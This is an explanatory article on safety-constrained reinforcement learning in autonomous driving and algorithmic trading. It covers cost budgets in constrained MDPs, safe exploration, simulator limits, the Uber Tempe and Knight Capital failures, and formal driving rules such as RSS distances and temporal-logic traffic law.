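# Safety-constrained reinforcement learning in autonomous driving and financial trading: the safety specifications and how they are validated

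## What does it mean to put a safety constraint on reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In standard reinforcement learning, the only goal is a high total reward, so anything the reward leaves out has no effect on what the program learns. Safety-constrained reinforcement learning, or safe reinforcement learning, adds explicit limits to that goal. For example, a car must keep a minimum distance from other cars, or a trading program must not lose more than a certain sum. Training then has to find the behaviour that earns the most reward while staying within the limits.

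Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define the aim as maximising cumulative reward "while satisfying safety constraints during training and deployment". "Satisfying" has at least four meanings in the research literature, and a system can satisfy a limit perfectly and still be dangerous if the limit is the wrong one.

### One car and one trading agent

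Suppose engineers train a program to drive a car across a city. Ten times a second the program receives the state, a description of the car's speed and position, the movements of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and the colour of the next traffic light. The program then outputs an action, here a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. The reward might be one point for every ten metres of progress towards the destination. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network. Training changes the network's internal numbers so that actions with high long-run reward become more likely.

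A trading agent (an "agent" is the program that acts) has the same parts. Its state is its holdings, its cash and recent prices. Its action is how many shares of each stock to buy or sell, and its reward is the change in the portfolio's value after fees.

Neither program knows at first which actions earn high rewards, so each has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which researchers call exploration. For example, the car pulls into a gap slightly smaller than any it has used before, or the trading agent sells a large holding all at once instead of in pieces. The policy improves when such an action works better than what the current policy would do, but other trials end in a dented bumper or a loss. Each program has to learn which actions are bad, and the most direct way to do that is to take them.

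### Cost, budget and the constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning models a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

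The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman introduced in 1999, adds a second number to every step. Next to the reward r there is now a cost c, which is zero when nothing unsafe happens and positive when something does. The designer also fixes a budget d, the most cost that the policy may accumulate. The problem becomes:

maximise over π:  J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to:  C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

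Here π is the policy, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and Σ sums over all steps. E averages over everything random, including the traffic, the market, and any randomness in the policy. A designer can set several costs, each with its own budget, such as one for collisions and one for harsh braking. The policies that meet every budget form the feasible set, and the solution is the policy in that set with the highest reward.

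The formula assumes that the feasible set is not empty. This is easy to guarantee for collisions, since a car that stays parked won't hit anything, but that car also earns no reward. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn that a loose cost function may leave the agent unsafe while it learns, and that a budget of zero or less may ruin its performance.

Training tends to use up the whole safety budget. As Kushwaha and colleagues explain, if a constraint affects the best policy, that policy meets it exactly, with nothing to spare. Suppose a cautious style of driving never crashes, while a brisk style earns more reward but crashes on two trips in a hundred. If these are the only two styles and the budget is one crash per hundred trips, the best solution is to drive briskly on half of all trips. More generally, Altman's theory allows optimal policies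 to randomise between actions so that they meet the budget exactly. In this example, the constraint holds even though passengers on the brisk trips face twice the average risk.

### What a budget of 0.01 collisions permits

If the cost is 1 when the car collides with something and 0 otherwise, a collision ends the trip, and future costs are not discounted (γ = 1), then the expected cost of a trip is the probability that it ends in a crash. With a budget of d = 0.01, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred satisfies the constraint.

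A limit of 0.01 collisions per trip allows a large commercial fleet many collisions, though it may look strict for a single car in a research simulator. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reached 500,000 paid rides a week across the United States in March 2026. A fleet of that size could have 5,000 collisions a week without breaking the constraint. The company operated in ten markets at the time. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that it operated in 15 American cities by the end of October, so the number for today's fleet is probably higher.

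Real driverless cars collide far less often than a budget of 0.01 collisions per ride allows. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 201 collisions and 4.08 million rides from the company's filings with the state regulator for the third quarter of 2026. That is about one collision per 20,000 rides, and the regulator counts any contact, however minor, even when the car is empty. A budget of 0.01 would have permitted 40,800 collisions, so it is some 200 times looser than present practice and barely constrains the car. (The fleet only supplies a realistic number of trips here; the arithmetic is the same however Waymo trains its software.) The budget also treats a scraped mirror and a death alike, since each adds 1 to the total.

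Discounting can loosen the budget further. With γ back at 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash half a minute into the trip happens at step 300, where the discount shrinks its cost from 1 to about 0.05. If all crashes came at that point, a budget of 0.01 would allow a crash on one trip in five. Discounting makes sense for money, because a later gain is worth somewhat less than an earlier one, but it makes little sense for injuries. Gu and colleagues list an alternative without a discount, the mean cost per step, but averaging over a long, uneventful drive makes a crash at the end count for less.

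### Four readings of "keep it safe"

The CMDP formula limits an average. Kushwaha and colleagues use this interpretation of a safety constraint for most of their survey because it covers many practical cases and has well-developed theory. Three other interpretations are common in the literature, and they can lead to sharply different conclusions about the same system.

A designer can limit the probability of a violation. For a trading agent, the violation might be bankruptcy, and the constraint is that the probability of the agent's wealth ever falling below a certain level must be at most δ, a small number. When the cost is 1 for a failure that ends the episode and 0 otherwise, as in the collision example without its discount, this is equivalent to a limit on average cost. The two constraints differ when costs vary in size, because the probability measures how often wealth falls below the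 level but not how far.

A limit on the worst tail of outcomes restricts the size of losses in the worst cases. It usually applies to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in a stated worst fraction of cases. Such limits do not fit the simple linear structure of the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), so they need special algorithms.

The strictest interpretation applies the limit at every step rather than to an average. For the car, the distance to the nearest vehicle must never fall below a set minimum.

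Two hypothetical trading policies show how much the choice matters. Each trading day is one episode, and the day's loss is its cost. Policy A loses $20,000 on five days in every hundred, and Policy B loses $100,000 on one day in every hundred. Both make money on all other days, and neither policy's loss during a day ever exceeds its loss at the close.

| Reading | Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
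| Average cost | $1,000 a day | Keeps it ($1,000) | Keeps it ($1,000) |
| Probability of a violation | Losses on at most 2% of days | Breaks it (5%) | Keeps it (1%) |
| Worst tail | Average loss of $50,000 on the worst 1% of days | Keeps it ($20,000) | Breaks it ($100,000) |
| Every step | Never more than $50,000 down | Keeps it | Breaks it |

The two policies have the same average loss, so a limit on the average does not distinguish them. The limit on probability favours the policy with the rare, large loss, and the limit on the tail favours policy A. The tail and every-step limits agree in this table, but they can disagree. If policy A lost $200,000 on one of its bad days in every ten thousand days, its average loss over the worst 1% of days would rise only to $21,800, well inside the tail limit, but the $200,000 loss would be four times the every-step limit.

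Kushwaha and colleagues also describe requirements about the order of events, such as always avoiding a certain area unless something else has happened first. Researchers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually or until something else occurs. A designer can often turn these rules into ordinary costs by adding a record of past events to the state.

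### Penalties, constraints, hard limits and soft ones

A simpler method than any of these is to subtract points for bad behaviour. The designer picks a weight λ and trains the policy on r − λc, so that each unit of cost takes λ points off the reward. Suppose the car earns one point per minute saved and loses 1,000 points per crash. A manoeuvre that saves two minutes and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash gains two points and loses one on average, so training favours it. If the penalty is raised to 10,000, training no longer favours that manoeuvre, but it does favour one that saves two minutes at a risk of one in ten thousand. The number of crashes therefore depends on how often such manoeuvres are possible, which the designer does not know beforehand.

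A designer who uses a penalty chooses how heavily to penalise a crash and finds out the crash rate afterwards, whereas a constraint limits the crash rate directly and the penalty weight, λ, follows from that limit. Under fairly mild mathematical conditions, some value of λ makes the penalised problem lead to the solution of the constrained one, and many algorithms search for it by raising λ whenever the crash rate exceeds the limit. A fixed, hand-picked penalty is not tied to any limit. Kushwaha and colleagues note that it needs tuning and does not guarantee that the policy stays within one.

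Constraints can be hard or soft, though writers use these terms inconsistently. Kushwaha and colleagues call every-step limits "hard", but they also write that the CMDP treats costs as "hard constraints", although it limits only their average. It is more useful to reserve "hard" for a limit that allows no violations, a convention close to one that Gu and colleagues cite from a survey in robotics and control theory. A soft limit allows some violations, up to a set budget or probability. By this definition, the 0.01 collision budget is a soft constraint.

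Hard limits are difficult to learn because a policy that sometimes acts at random will eventually break them. Engineers therefore often enforce them with a safety filter, a separate component that checks each proposed action and blocks or changes it if it would break the limit. The filter has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second, six metres behind another, satisfies a rule that the gap must never fall below five metres. But if its brakes take half a second to respond, it will cover 15 metres before it begins to slow. If the vehicle in front brakes just as hard, no action available to the policy will keep the gap at five metres or more.

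A filter also needs something it can measure. Gu and colleagues report a distinction between explicit limits, which have an exact expression that a computer can evaluate at each step, and implicit ones, such as the probability of a crash in the next step, which have none. Designers who care about crashes therefore often specify a distance instead, which is easier to check but may not correspond exactly to the risk of a crash.

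### Two separate checks

Gu and colleagues quote an older definition of safety in which people label the states of the world as safe or unsafe, and an agent is safe if it never reaches the unsafe ones. Safety can therefore fail because people mislabel a state or because the agent reaches one they correctly labelled unsafe. Finding the first kind of failure requires validating the specification, which means checking that a limit expresses what the domain requires, while finding the second requires verifying that the trained policy keeps the limit.

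A car can pass verification even when its specification fails validation. Suppose the only rule is that the gap to the vehicle in front must never fall below five metres, and exhaustive testing confirms that the policy never breaks it. The same policy may still pass within 20 centimetres of a cyclist, because the rule doesn't cover anything beside the car. More test miles scored against the same rule would not reveal the problem, so someone who knows about roads has to notice that the rule leaves out cyclists.

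It is just as common for a policy to break a sound specification. Suppose a trading firm caps any single share at 10% of its portfolio so that the collapse of one company cannot bankrupt it, and its risk staff have good reason to think the cap serves this purpose. The trained policy earns most by keeping 9.9% of the portfolio in one share. Engineers then simulate an overnight rise of 25% in that share's price. The holding grows to about 12% of the portfolio without any trade, and the policy, which met no such jump in training, does not sell. Rewriting the cap would not help, so the remedy is more training or a filter that forces the sale.

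## Why do driving and trading need safety while the system learns as well as in use?

A program can lose millions of chess games while learning without hurting anyone, but a car that learned this way on public roads would endanger pedestrians with its early mistakes, and a trading program would risk somebody's money. Researchers therefore argue that constraints should hold both while a policy is being learned and during execution, when it acts in the real domain. Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, call safety "a key property in both training and execution" and give driving and finance as examples.

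### The argument for safe exploration

A survey, *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), distinguishes safe deployment from safe exploration. Safe deployment requires only that the finished policy stay within its limits, no matter how often the program broke them in training. Safe exploration requires that no catastrophe happen at any point in training.

Safe exploration is harder to achieve than safety in use, because trial and error includes trying bad actions. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) points out that performance oscillates during learning under most algorithms, so a policy that drove acceptably after one update may drive worse after the next. A limit on expected cost does not solve this by itself. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous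 Driving* that such limits protect the car only once training has converged, meaning that the policy has settled down.

Simulators give an idea of how much damage unprotected learning would do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained several programs in a driving simulator called MetaDrive and counted their collisions. Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms had between about 7,400 and 45,000 collisions each over a million steps. At ten decisions a second, a million steps is about 28 hours of driving, so even the lowest total averages more than four collisions a minute. When a person could take over the wheel, there were 32 collisions in 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of that rate.

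Zhang and Weng want every policy during training to respect the limits, so training has to start from a policy that already does. They think such a policy is often easy to find, because a robot can stay where it is and an investor can hold cash. But a broker who has promised to buy a million shares by the close can't hold cash, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway isn't safe. For harder cases, they suggest starting with a policy that comes from an expert or from training in an imperfect simulator.

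None of the experiments in these two papers put anyone at risk. Hu and colleagues used the MetaDrive simulator, while Zhang and Weng used randomly generated problems, a robot-navigation benchmark and share prices from 2019. Both papers argue for protection during training that could put people at risk, but neither carried out such training, which raises the question of whether companies do.

### Where Waymo and RBC train

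Waymo does its reinforcement learning in simulation. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes an "inner learning loop" in which a simulator plays out traffic situations, a program called the Critic evaluates the driving, and the driving software receives rewards or penalties for its actions.

The investment bank RBC Capital Markets took a similar route with Aiden, a program that executes clients' orders. A client asks for a certain number of shares within a set time, and Aiden decides how to split the purchase into smaller orders. Its reward depends on how its prices compare with a benchmark, such as the market's average price over the period. According to RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research arm, Aiden could not enter the real market before it had learned which decisions work, and waiting years for it to gain enough experience was impractical. The developers instead used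 historical trading data to build a simulated market in which several agents can compete and learn from one another. Aiden has since gone live for equities, according to the trade-press article *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*.

At both companies, the learning program crashes and loses money only in simulation, so the simple argument for safety during learning does not apply to them. A strict limit on crashes during training could even hinder learning, since the policy learns from simulated crashes what leads to a real one.

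### What a simulator gets wrong

When a policy learns in a simulator, the danger comes from the simulator's errors. Training reinforces any action that earns reward, including one that works only because of a mistake in the simulation. If simulated pedestrians always step back from an approaching car, training doesn't teach the policy to slow down for them, which becomes dangerous once the policy drives among real pedestrians.

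Trading has a similar problem, which RBC Borealis illustrates with an order for 2,250 shares. Only 500 are on sale at the lowest price, 166.00, so the order buys the rest at 166.01, 166.02 and 166.03, which raises the price. A program trained in a simulator that let it buy all 2,250 shares at 166.00 would learn that large orders cost nothing extra. Zhang and Weng's stock experiment makes a similar simplification by executing every trade at the recorded closing price, which is reasonable for a small portfolio but badly wrong for a large one.

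Waymo also found replayed traffic inadequate because the recorded cars do not react to the tested car. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* therefore recommends closed-loop simulation, in which the other road users respond. But those responses are predictions and can be wrong. Waymo builds its driver, simulator and Critic on the same underlying model, so an error in predicting how cyclists behave, for example, could in principle appear in all three. Waymo reports no such case, but says that driving without a human reveals situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

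### How the danger returns after release

Starting in simulation is not enough, because companies keep changing their policies. Waymo describes an outer loop in which the Critic flags poor driving on real trips. The company generates better alternatives, trains the software on them, tests the result in simulation, and releases it once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. The learning happens off the road, but over several months the public still shares the road with a series of different policies. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* proposes that each new policy must perform no worse than the one before, so that if the first is safe, later ones are too. This rule is for a learning algorithm, but it makes just as much sense for software releases.

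Further learning can make a working policy worse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Execution*, first trained a simulated car to imitate a conventional controller, and it completed 70% of its test drives without a violation. In one comparison, the policy then continued to learn from estimated rewards alone, while a safety filter corrected its actions. After a million more steps, the researchers switched the filter off, and the policy completed 42% of drives. A method that also learned from the filter's corrections, and tied its estimates to recorded results, reached 100%.

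It is harder to tell whether Aiden still learns after release. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* says that it learns "from its experiences in the market" and adjusts in real time. The launch statement in Markets Media says that it can learn from each of its previous actions, and a later announcement in Finextra is similar. These statements could mean that the network keeps training while it trades, or that a fixed network responds to what it observes. A fixed network could still change its behaviour during an order, because Aiden's inputs include measurements of the market and of its own recent actions, and its design carries information from one step to the next. The technical account describes training only in the simulated market, so a fixed network is more likely. The difference matters for testing because a policy that keeps learning may change after it is tested, and the results may then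 no longer describe it.

### Systems that learn on real roads and in real markets

Some research vehicles do learn while driving. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work by Kendall and colleagues in which a real vehicle learned to drive in simple surroundings. In 2025, Li and colleagues trained a vehicle among pedestrians, bicycles and cars on the campus roads of Tianjin University. A human supervisor could take over at any moment, and the algorithm learned from each takeover by giving a high value to the human's action and a low value to the action it replaced.

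Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second. The paper gives this as about two hours, but it works out to closer to three. For the first 10,000 steps, the vehicle's behaviour was "highly random" and the supervisor often had to take over. Takeovers then became less frequent, but increased again around step 50,000, when the vehicle began to encounter pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic. By step 80,000, it could complete the route alone.

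*Beyond Safe Execution*, from the same group, used an automatic filter to protect a ground vehicle as it learned on set obstacle courses. The vehicle started from 24 human demonstrations and, after training, succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on a course it had never seen. In both experiments, the argument for safe exploration applies directly, and the protection came from outside the policy.

Evidence of live learning in trading is thinner. The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, looked at machine learning in trading algorithms in 2023 and found no reinforcement learning. The models it saw mainly predicted prices. *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (AFM, 2026) reported from a survey of 323 institutions that firms trading with their own money also use AI to optimise their strategies, which may or may not involve reinforcement learning. A separate AFM summary lists harmful outcomes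 from self-learning trading algorithms as a risk to markets, but this does not show that any have occurred. Trading firms have good reason to keep their methods secret, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that none exist.

### Two accidents that did not involve reinforcement learning

The campus vehicle depended on an attentive supervisor. So did the self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, which struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road on March 18, 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it predicted her path without using her earlier movements.

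At 45 miles an hour, the car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. Braking within the system's own limits would have stopped it in about 40 metres. But once the system recognised an emergency, a rule meant to prevent false alarms suppressed braking for one second. Another rule blocked maximum braking if it could no longer prevent the collision. The design relied on the operator to step in, and she had been looking down towards her phone.

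The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and weak supervision by Arizona's transport department. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. The findings concern an inattentive person, hand-designed rules and bad management, not reinforcement learning. They are still relevant to training with a human supervisor, because people pay less attention as a system needs them less. A supervisor is busy while a vehicle drives at random, but not once it has completed its route several times. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash, most of them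 minor.

The American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million after an incomplete software update, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). In July 2012 a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched it on. On August 1 the old function began sending orders without checking whether it had already bought or sold enough. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

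Knight's software followed fixed instructions and did not learn, so this was not a reinforcement learning failure either. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving its router with those that entered it, and no firm-wide capital limit that could stop orders automatically. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had no means of enforcing it and had not connected the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure.

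### How the two domains differ

| | Driving | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Not a death or a serious injury | Often, with more money, though a large loss can destroy a firm |
| How fast does it happen? | In seconds (5.6 from detection to impact in Tempe) | In fractions of a second (Knight averaged about 1,500 trades a second) |
| Who suffers? | Passengers and strangers on the road | The firm and its clients first, then other traders |
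| How rare are failures? | Crashes are rare and deaths much rarer | Small losses are common and ruinous ones rare |
| How fast do conditions change? | Roads and habits change slowly, though a new city may differ | Prices can change by the second, and other traders respond |
| Is some loss normal? | No crash is an acceptable part of a trip | Yes, even for a profitable strategy |

Other traders can suffer badly too. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so some people bought or sold at worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others at better prices.

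Because some loss is normal in trading, a firm can give a new policy $10,000, let it explore in the real market, and write off the money if it fails. Developers of driving systems can use low speeds or closed tracks, but they cannot limit the possible harm to a pedestrian to a small, acceptable amount. However, orders from a small trading account barely move prices, so the policy learns little about the effect of the large orders it may later place.

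Another reason to train in simulation is that live driving provides few examples of rare events. At about one collision per 20,000 rides, the rate in Waymo's California filings, a single car would need years to experience a handful. Trading firms have more reason to keep training their systems after release, because a market simulator built on last year's prices goes out of date faster than a model of a road junction.

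## Which safety rules are written down for a self-driving car?

Before a driving policy can learn to stay within a limit, someone has to write the limit in a form that a computer can check several times a second. Most of these limits concern distances and speeds before a collision. More detailed specifications also cover traffic law and what a car should do when it can't follow every rule at once.

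### A cost for each collision

The simplest specification gives the car a penalty of 1 for every collision, which requires very little measurement, at least in simulation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in the driving simulator CARLA, using a car whose only sensor detected collisions. Each collision ended the episode and brought a penalty.

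The rule penalises only contact, so a car that passes 10 centimetres from a child at 50 kilometres an hour receives no penalty. As a policy improves, it also has fewer collisions to learn from. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) suggest basing the penalty on the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that it reflects severity. Energy grows with the square of speed, so the penalty for hitting a pedestrian at 10 metres per second is about four times that at 5, and braking reduces it even when the car can't avoid the collision.

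A collision count can be used as a training cost and as a test result, but not as a safety filter, because a filter has to act before the collision happens.

### Time to collision

Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is three seconds. A typical rule requires the time to collision to stay above two seconds. To apply the rule, the car has to measure the gap and both speeds, and it has to know which vehicle will be in front.

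Which vehicle is in front can depend on the lane the car chooses. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car travelling at 5 metres per second towards a point where its lane splits in two. Each branch has another car 5.5 metres ahead. The car on the right is moving at 2 metres per second, so the gap would close at 3 metres per second and the time to collision would be 1.8 seconds, which violates the rule. The car on the left is also moving at 5 metres per second, so the gap would not close and the rule permits that lane.

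As the left lane shows, the rule does not catch small gaps between cars travelling at equal speeds, because the time to collision is then infinite. Two cars driving two metres apart at 30 m/s satisfy the rule, but if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car brakes just as hard half a second later, they collide 0.75 seconds after the front car starts braking. The calculation assumes that other vehicles keep their current speed. The MakSafe software allows for constant acceleration, but Labzhaniia and colleagues state that its verdicts hold only under the assumed forecast.

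Time to collision can still be used in training, in a safety filter and in testing. A designer can penalize every step in which it falls below two seconds, or build a filter that blocks any lane change that would break this limit. The MakSafe check takes well under a millisecond. For testing, *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) lists several earlier methods that use time to collision to find critical moments in traffic data.

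### The RSS safe distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. RSS aims for a car that never causes a collision. It does not aim for a car that is never in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it. The rules interpret the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. They cover cutting in, right of way, poor visibility and evasive manoeuvres, but the best known requires a car to keep enough distance to avoid hitting the car in front if that car stops suddenly.

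Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as RSS assumes it can, at b₂. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it is accelerating at a throughout that time. It then brakes at b₁, which is gentler than b₂. With v₁ for the rear car's speed and v₂ for the front car's, the smallest safe gap is:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

If the result is negative, d is zero. Take two cars at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 m/s², rear braking of 4 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s². The terms are then:

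- v₁ρ, the distance the rear car covers at its original speed before it responds: 30 × 0.5 = 15 metres.
- ½aρ², the extra distance from accelerating during that half-second: about 0.4 metres.
- (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁), the rear car's braking distance. It is now travelling at 31.5 metres per second, so it needs 31.5² / 8, or about 124 metres.
- v₂² / (2b₂), the front car's braking distance: 30² / 16, or about 56 metres. The formula subtracts this because the front car also moves forward before it stops.

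The total is about 83 metres. The formula compares only where the cars stop, which is enough because the front car brakes harder. After their speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

If the gap falls below d, RSS prescribes a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b₁ or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. From any safe moment, the response leads to another safe moment with no collision in between, and the same argument applies from there. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for this rule with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. When several cars are nearby, the car calculates the acceleration permitted for each one and uses the lowest.

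The proof holds only if the parameters are right, and the distance is very sensitive to them:

| Response time | Rear braking (m/s²) | Front braking (m/s²) | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 | 8 | 83 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 | 8 | 42 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 | 8 | 21 m |
| 1 s | 4 | 8 | 111 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 | 10 | 94 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 | Unlimited | 139 m |

Raising the rear car's assumed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² halves the required following distance, from 83 metres to 42. Suppose a manufacturer chooses 6 m/s², and one of its cars follows at 42 metres on worn tyres that limit its braking to 4 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 18 metres per second, or 65 kilometres an hour. Assuming 4 m/s² for every car prevents this crash but reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. At this speed, with cars five metres long, a lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour if they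 all keep 83 metres apart, compared with 2,300 at 42 metres.

The front car's maximum braking is harder to set because the car behind cannot measure it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a high value covers more real cars but makes the car behind drive very defensively, and that an unlimited value means treating every car ahead as if it were stationary. They argue that regulators should set the parameters, with different values for human drivers and for wet or icy roads. That seems right, because a manufacturer that sets its own could shorten its cars' following distance to make them more attractive to passengers, without changing the proof.

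Published figures for a safe following distance differ widely. BGN, a workplace accident insurer, quotes the German rule of thumb of half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 54 metres at this speed. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues use a formula similar to that of RSS, but without the acceleration term. They assume a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the rear car and 10.5 m/s² for the front one, which gives only 11 metres, yet more than a third of the human-driven vehicles they checked still broke the rule. The UN uses a less numerical standard, that of a competent and careful human driver.

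To apply RSS, a car must measure the gap and both speeds, and have a value for its own braking ability on the road it is on. The rule doesn't cover cases outside its assumptions, such as a front car that hits a stationary lorry and stops faster than any brakes could stop it. Measurement errors also matter, but Yan and colleagues took the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator, so their policy was never exposed to sensor errors like a gap measurement that is wrong by five metres.

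RSS is stricter than time to collision where it needs to be. In the MakSafe example, it would require 6.6 metres behind the car on the left with the first set of parameters above, so the 5.5-metre gap would fail. RSS works naturally as a filter, and *Vision Zero* (2019) describes its original purpose as a "safety seal" on the car's decisions. Safe distances also work in training, where Yan and colleagues use one, calculated slightly differently, both in the reward and to select which of up to 11 neural networks should act. In testing, *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* uses the RSS distance to define which situations count as critical under an international standard for test scenarios.

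### Every position that others could reach

RSS works out a worst case for each kind of encounter. A more general method calculates the reachable set, which is every position another road user could reach, and requires the self-driving car to stay out of it. Suppose another car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After one second, it will be between 6 and 11.5 metres further along the road. After two seconds, the range is 6.25 to 26 metres, because the other car may have stopped or may have sped up the whole time. The set also widens because the other car can steer.

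*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) checks driving decisions against the predicted positions of other road users. The decisions come from a large language model rather than reinforcement learning, but the check would work the same way for a trained policy. At each time step, the program marks the positions that other road users may occupy. It then calculates which states the car can reach without touching a marked position or breaking a traffic rule on the way. If there are no such states at some step, the car has no compliant action left and carries out a fail-safe plan.

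The exact set of states is usually too hard to compute, so Lin and colleagues use a slightly larger set that encloses it. If the larger set is empty, the exact one must be too. But the exact set can be empty even when the larger one is not, so a planner still has to find an actual path through the larger set before the car can rely on it.

A set that includes every physically possible movement may cover the whole road within a few seconds. An oncoming car could swerve across the centre line, and a rule that allowed for this would forbid driving on most two-way roads. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes earlier work that leaves out any behaviour for which the other driver alone would be to blame. This keeps traffic moving, but the rule offers no protection against a drunk driver in the wrong lane. Krasowski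 warns in the thesis *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that without a tight specification, the only action a program can verify may be a trivial one, such as standing still at a junction.

The car has to measure the position, speed and direction of every road user nearby, and it needs a map and sensible limits on how each of them can move. Reachable sets are mainly useful as filters. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, describe methods that treat any overlap between the car's reachable set and a neighbour's as unsafe, and replace a risky action with the nearest safe one. They object that fixed boundaries produce much the same response whether the neighbour is going straight on or about to turn. Their own system adjusts the boundary to the predicted interaction. This should let the car use more of the road, but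 the boundary's safety then depends on a learned prediction, which is harder to check than a limit on acceleration. A designer could also penalize each overlap during training, or count overlaps in a test.

### Traffic law in temporal logic

None of these rules would stop a car from running a red light at an empty junction. To prevent that, the specification has to include traffic law, and some laws already contain numerical limits. According to *Safety distance* on oesterreich.gv.at, a driver overtaking a cyclist in Austria must leave at least 1.5 metres in built-up areas and 2 metres elsewhere. But at 30 kilometres an hour or less, the driver may reduce the distance "in accordance with road safety", which a computer cannot check as written.

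The German law on following distance generally requires a gap large enough for a driver to stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly, but it gives no number. To turn this and other laws into formulas, Maierhofer and colleagues collected the relevant statutes and court decisions, rewrote them precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check them, defined the terms, and combined the terms in temporal logic.

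Their ordinary-language version of the following rule adds an exception. If another car cuts in and makes the gap too small, the car behind has a set time to restore it, which they put at three seconds. With shortened names, the formula is:

G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) ) ⇒ safe_distance )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(…) | At every moment of the drive |
| ∧ | And |
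| ¬ | Not |
| O[0, 3 s](…) | At least once in the past three seconds |
| P(…) | At the previous time step |
| ⇒ | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |

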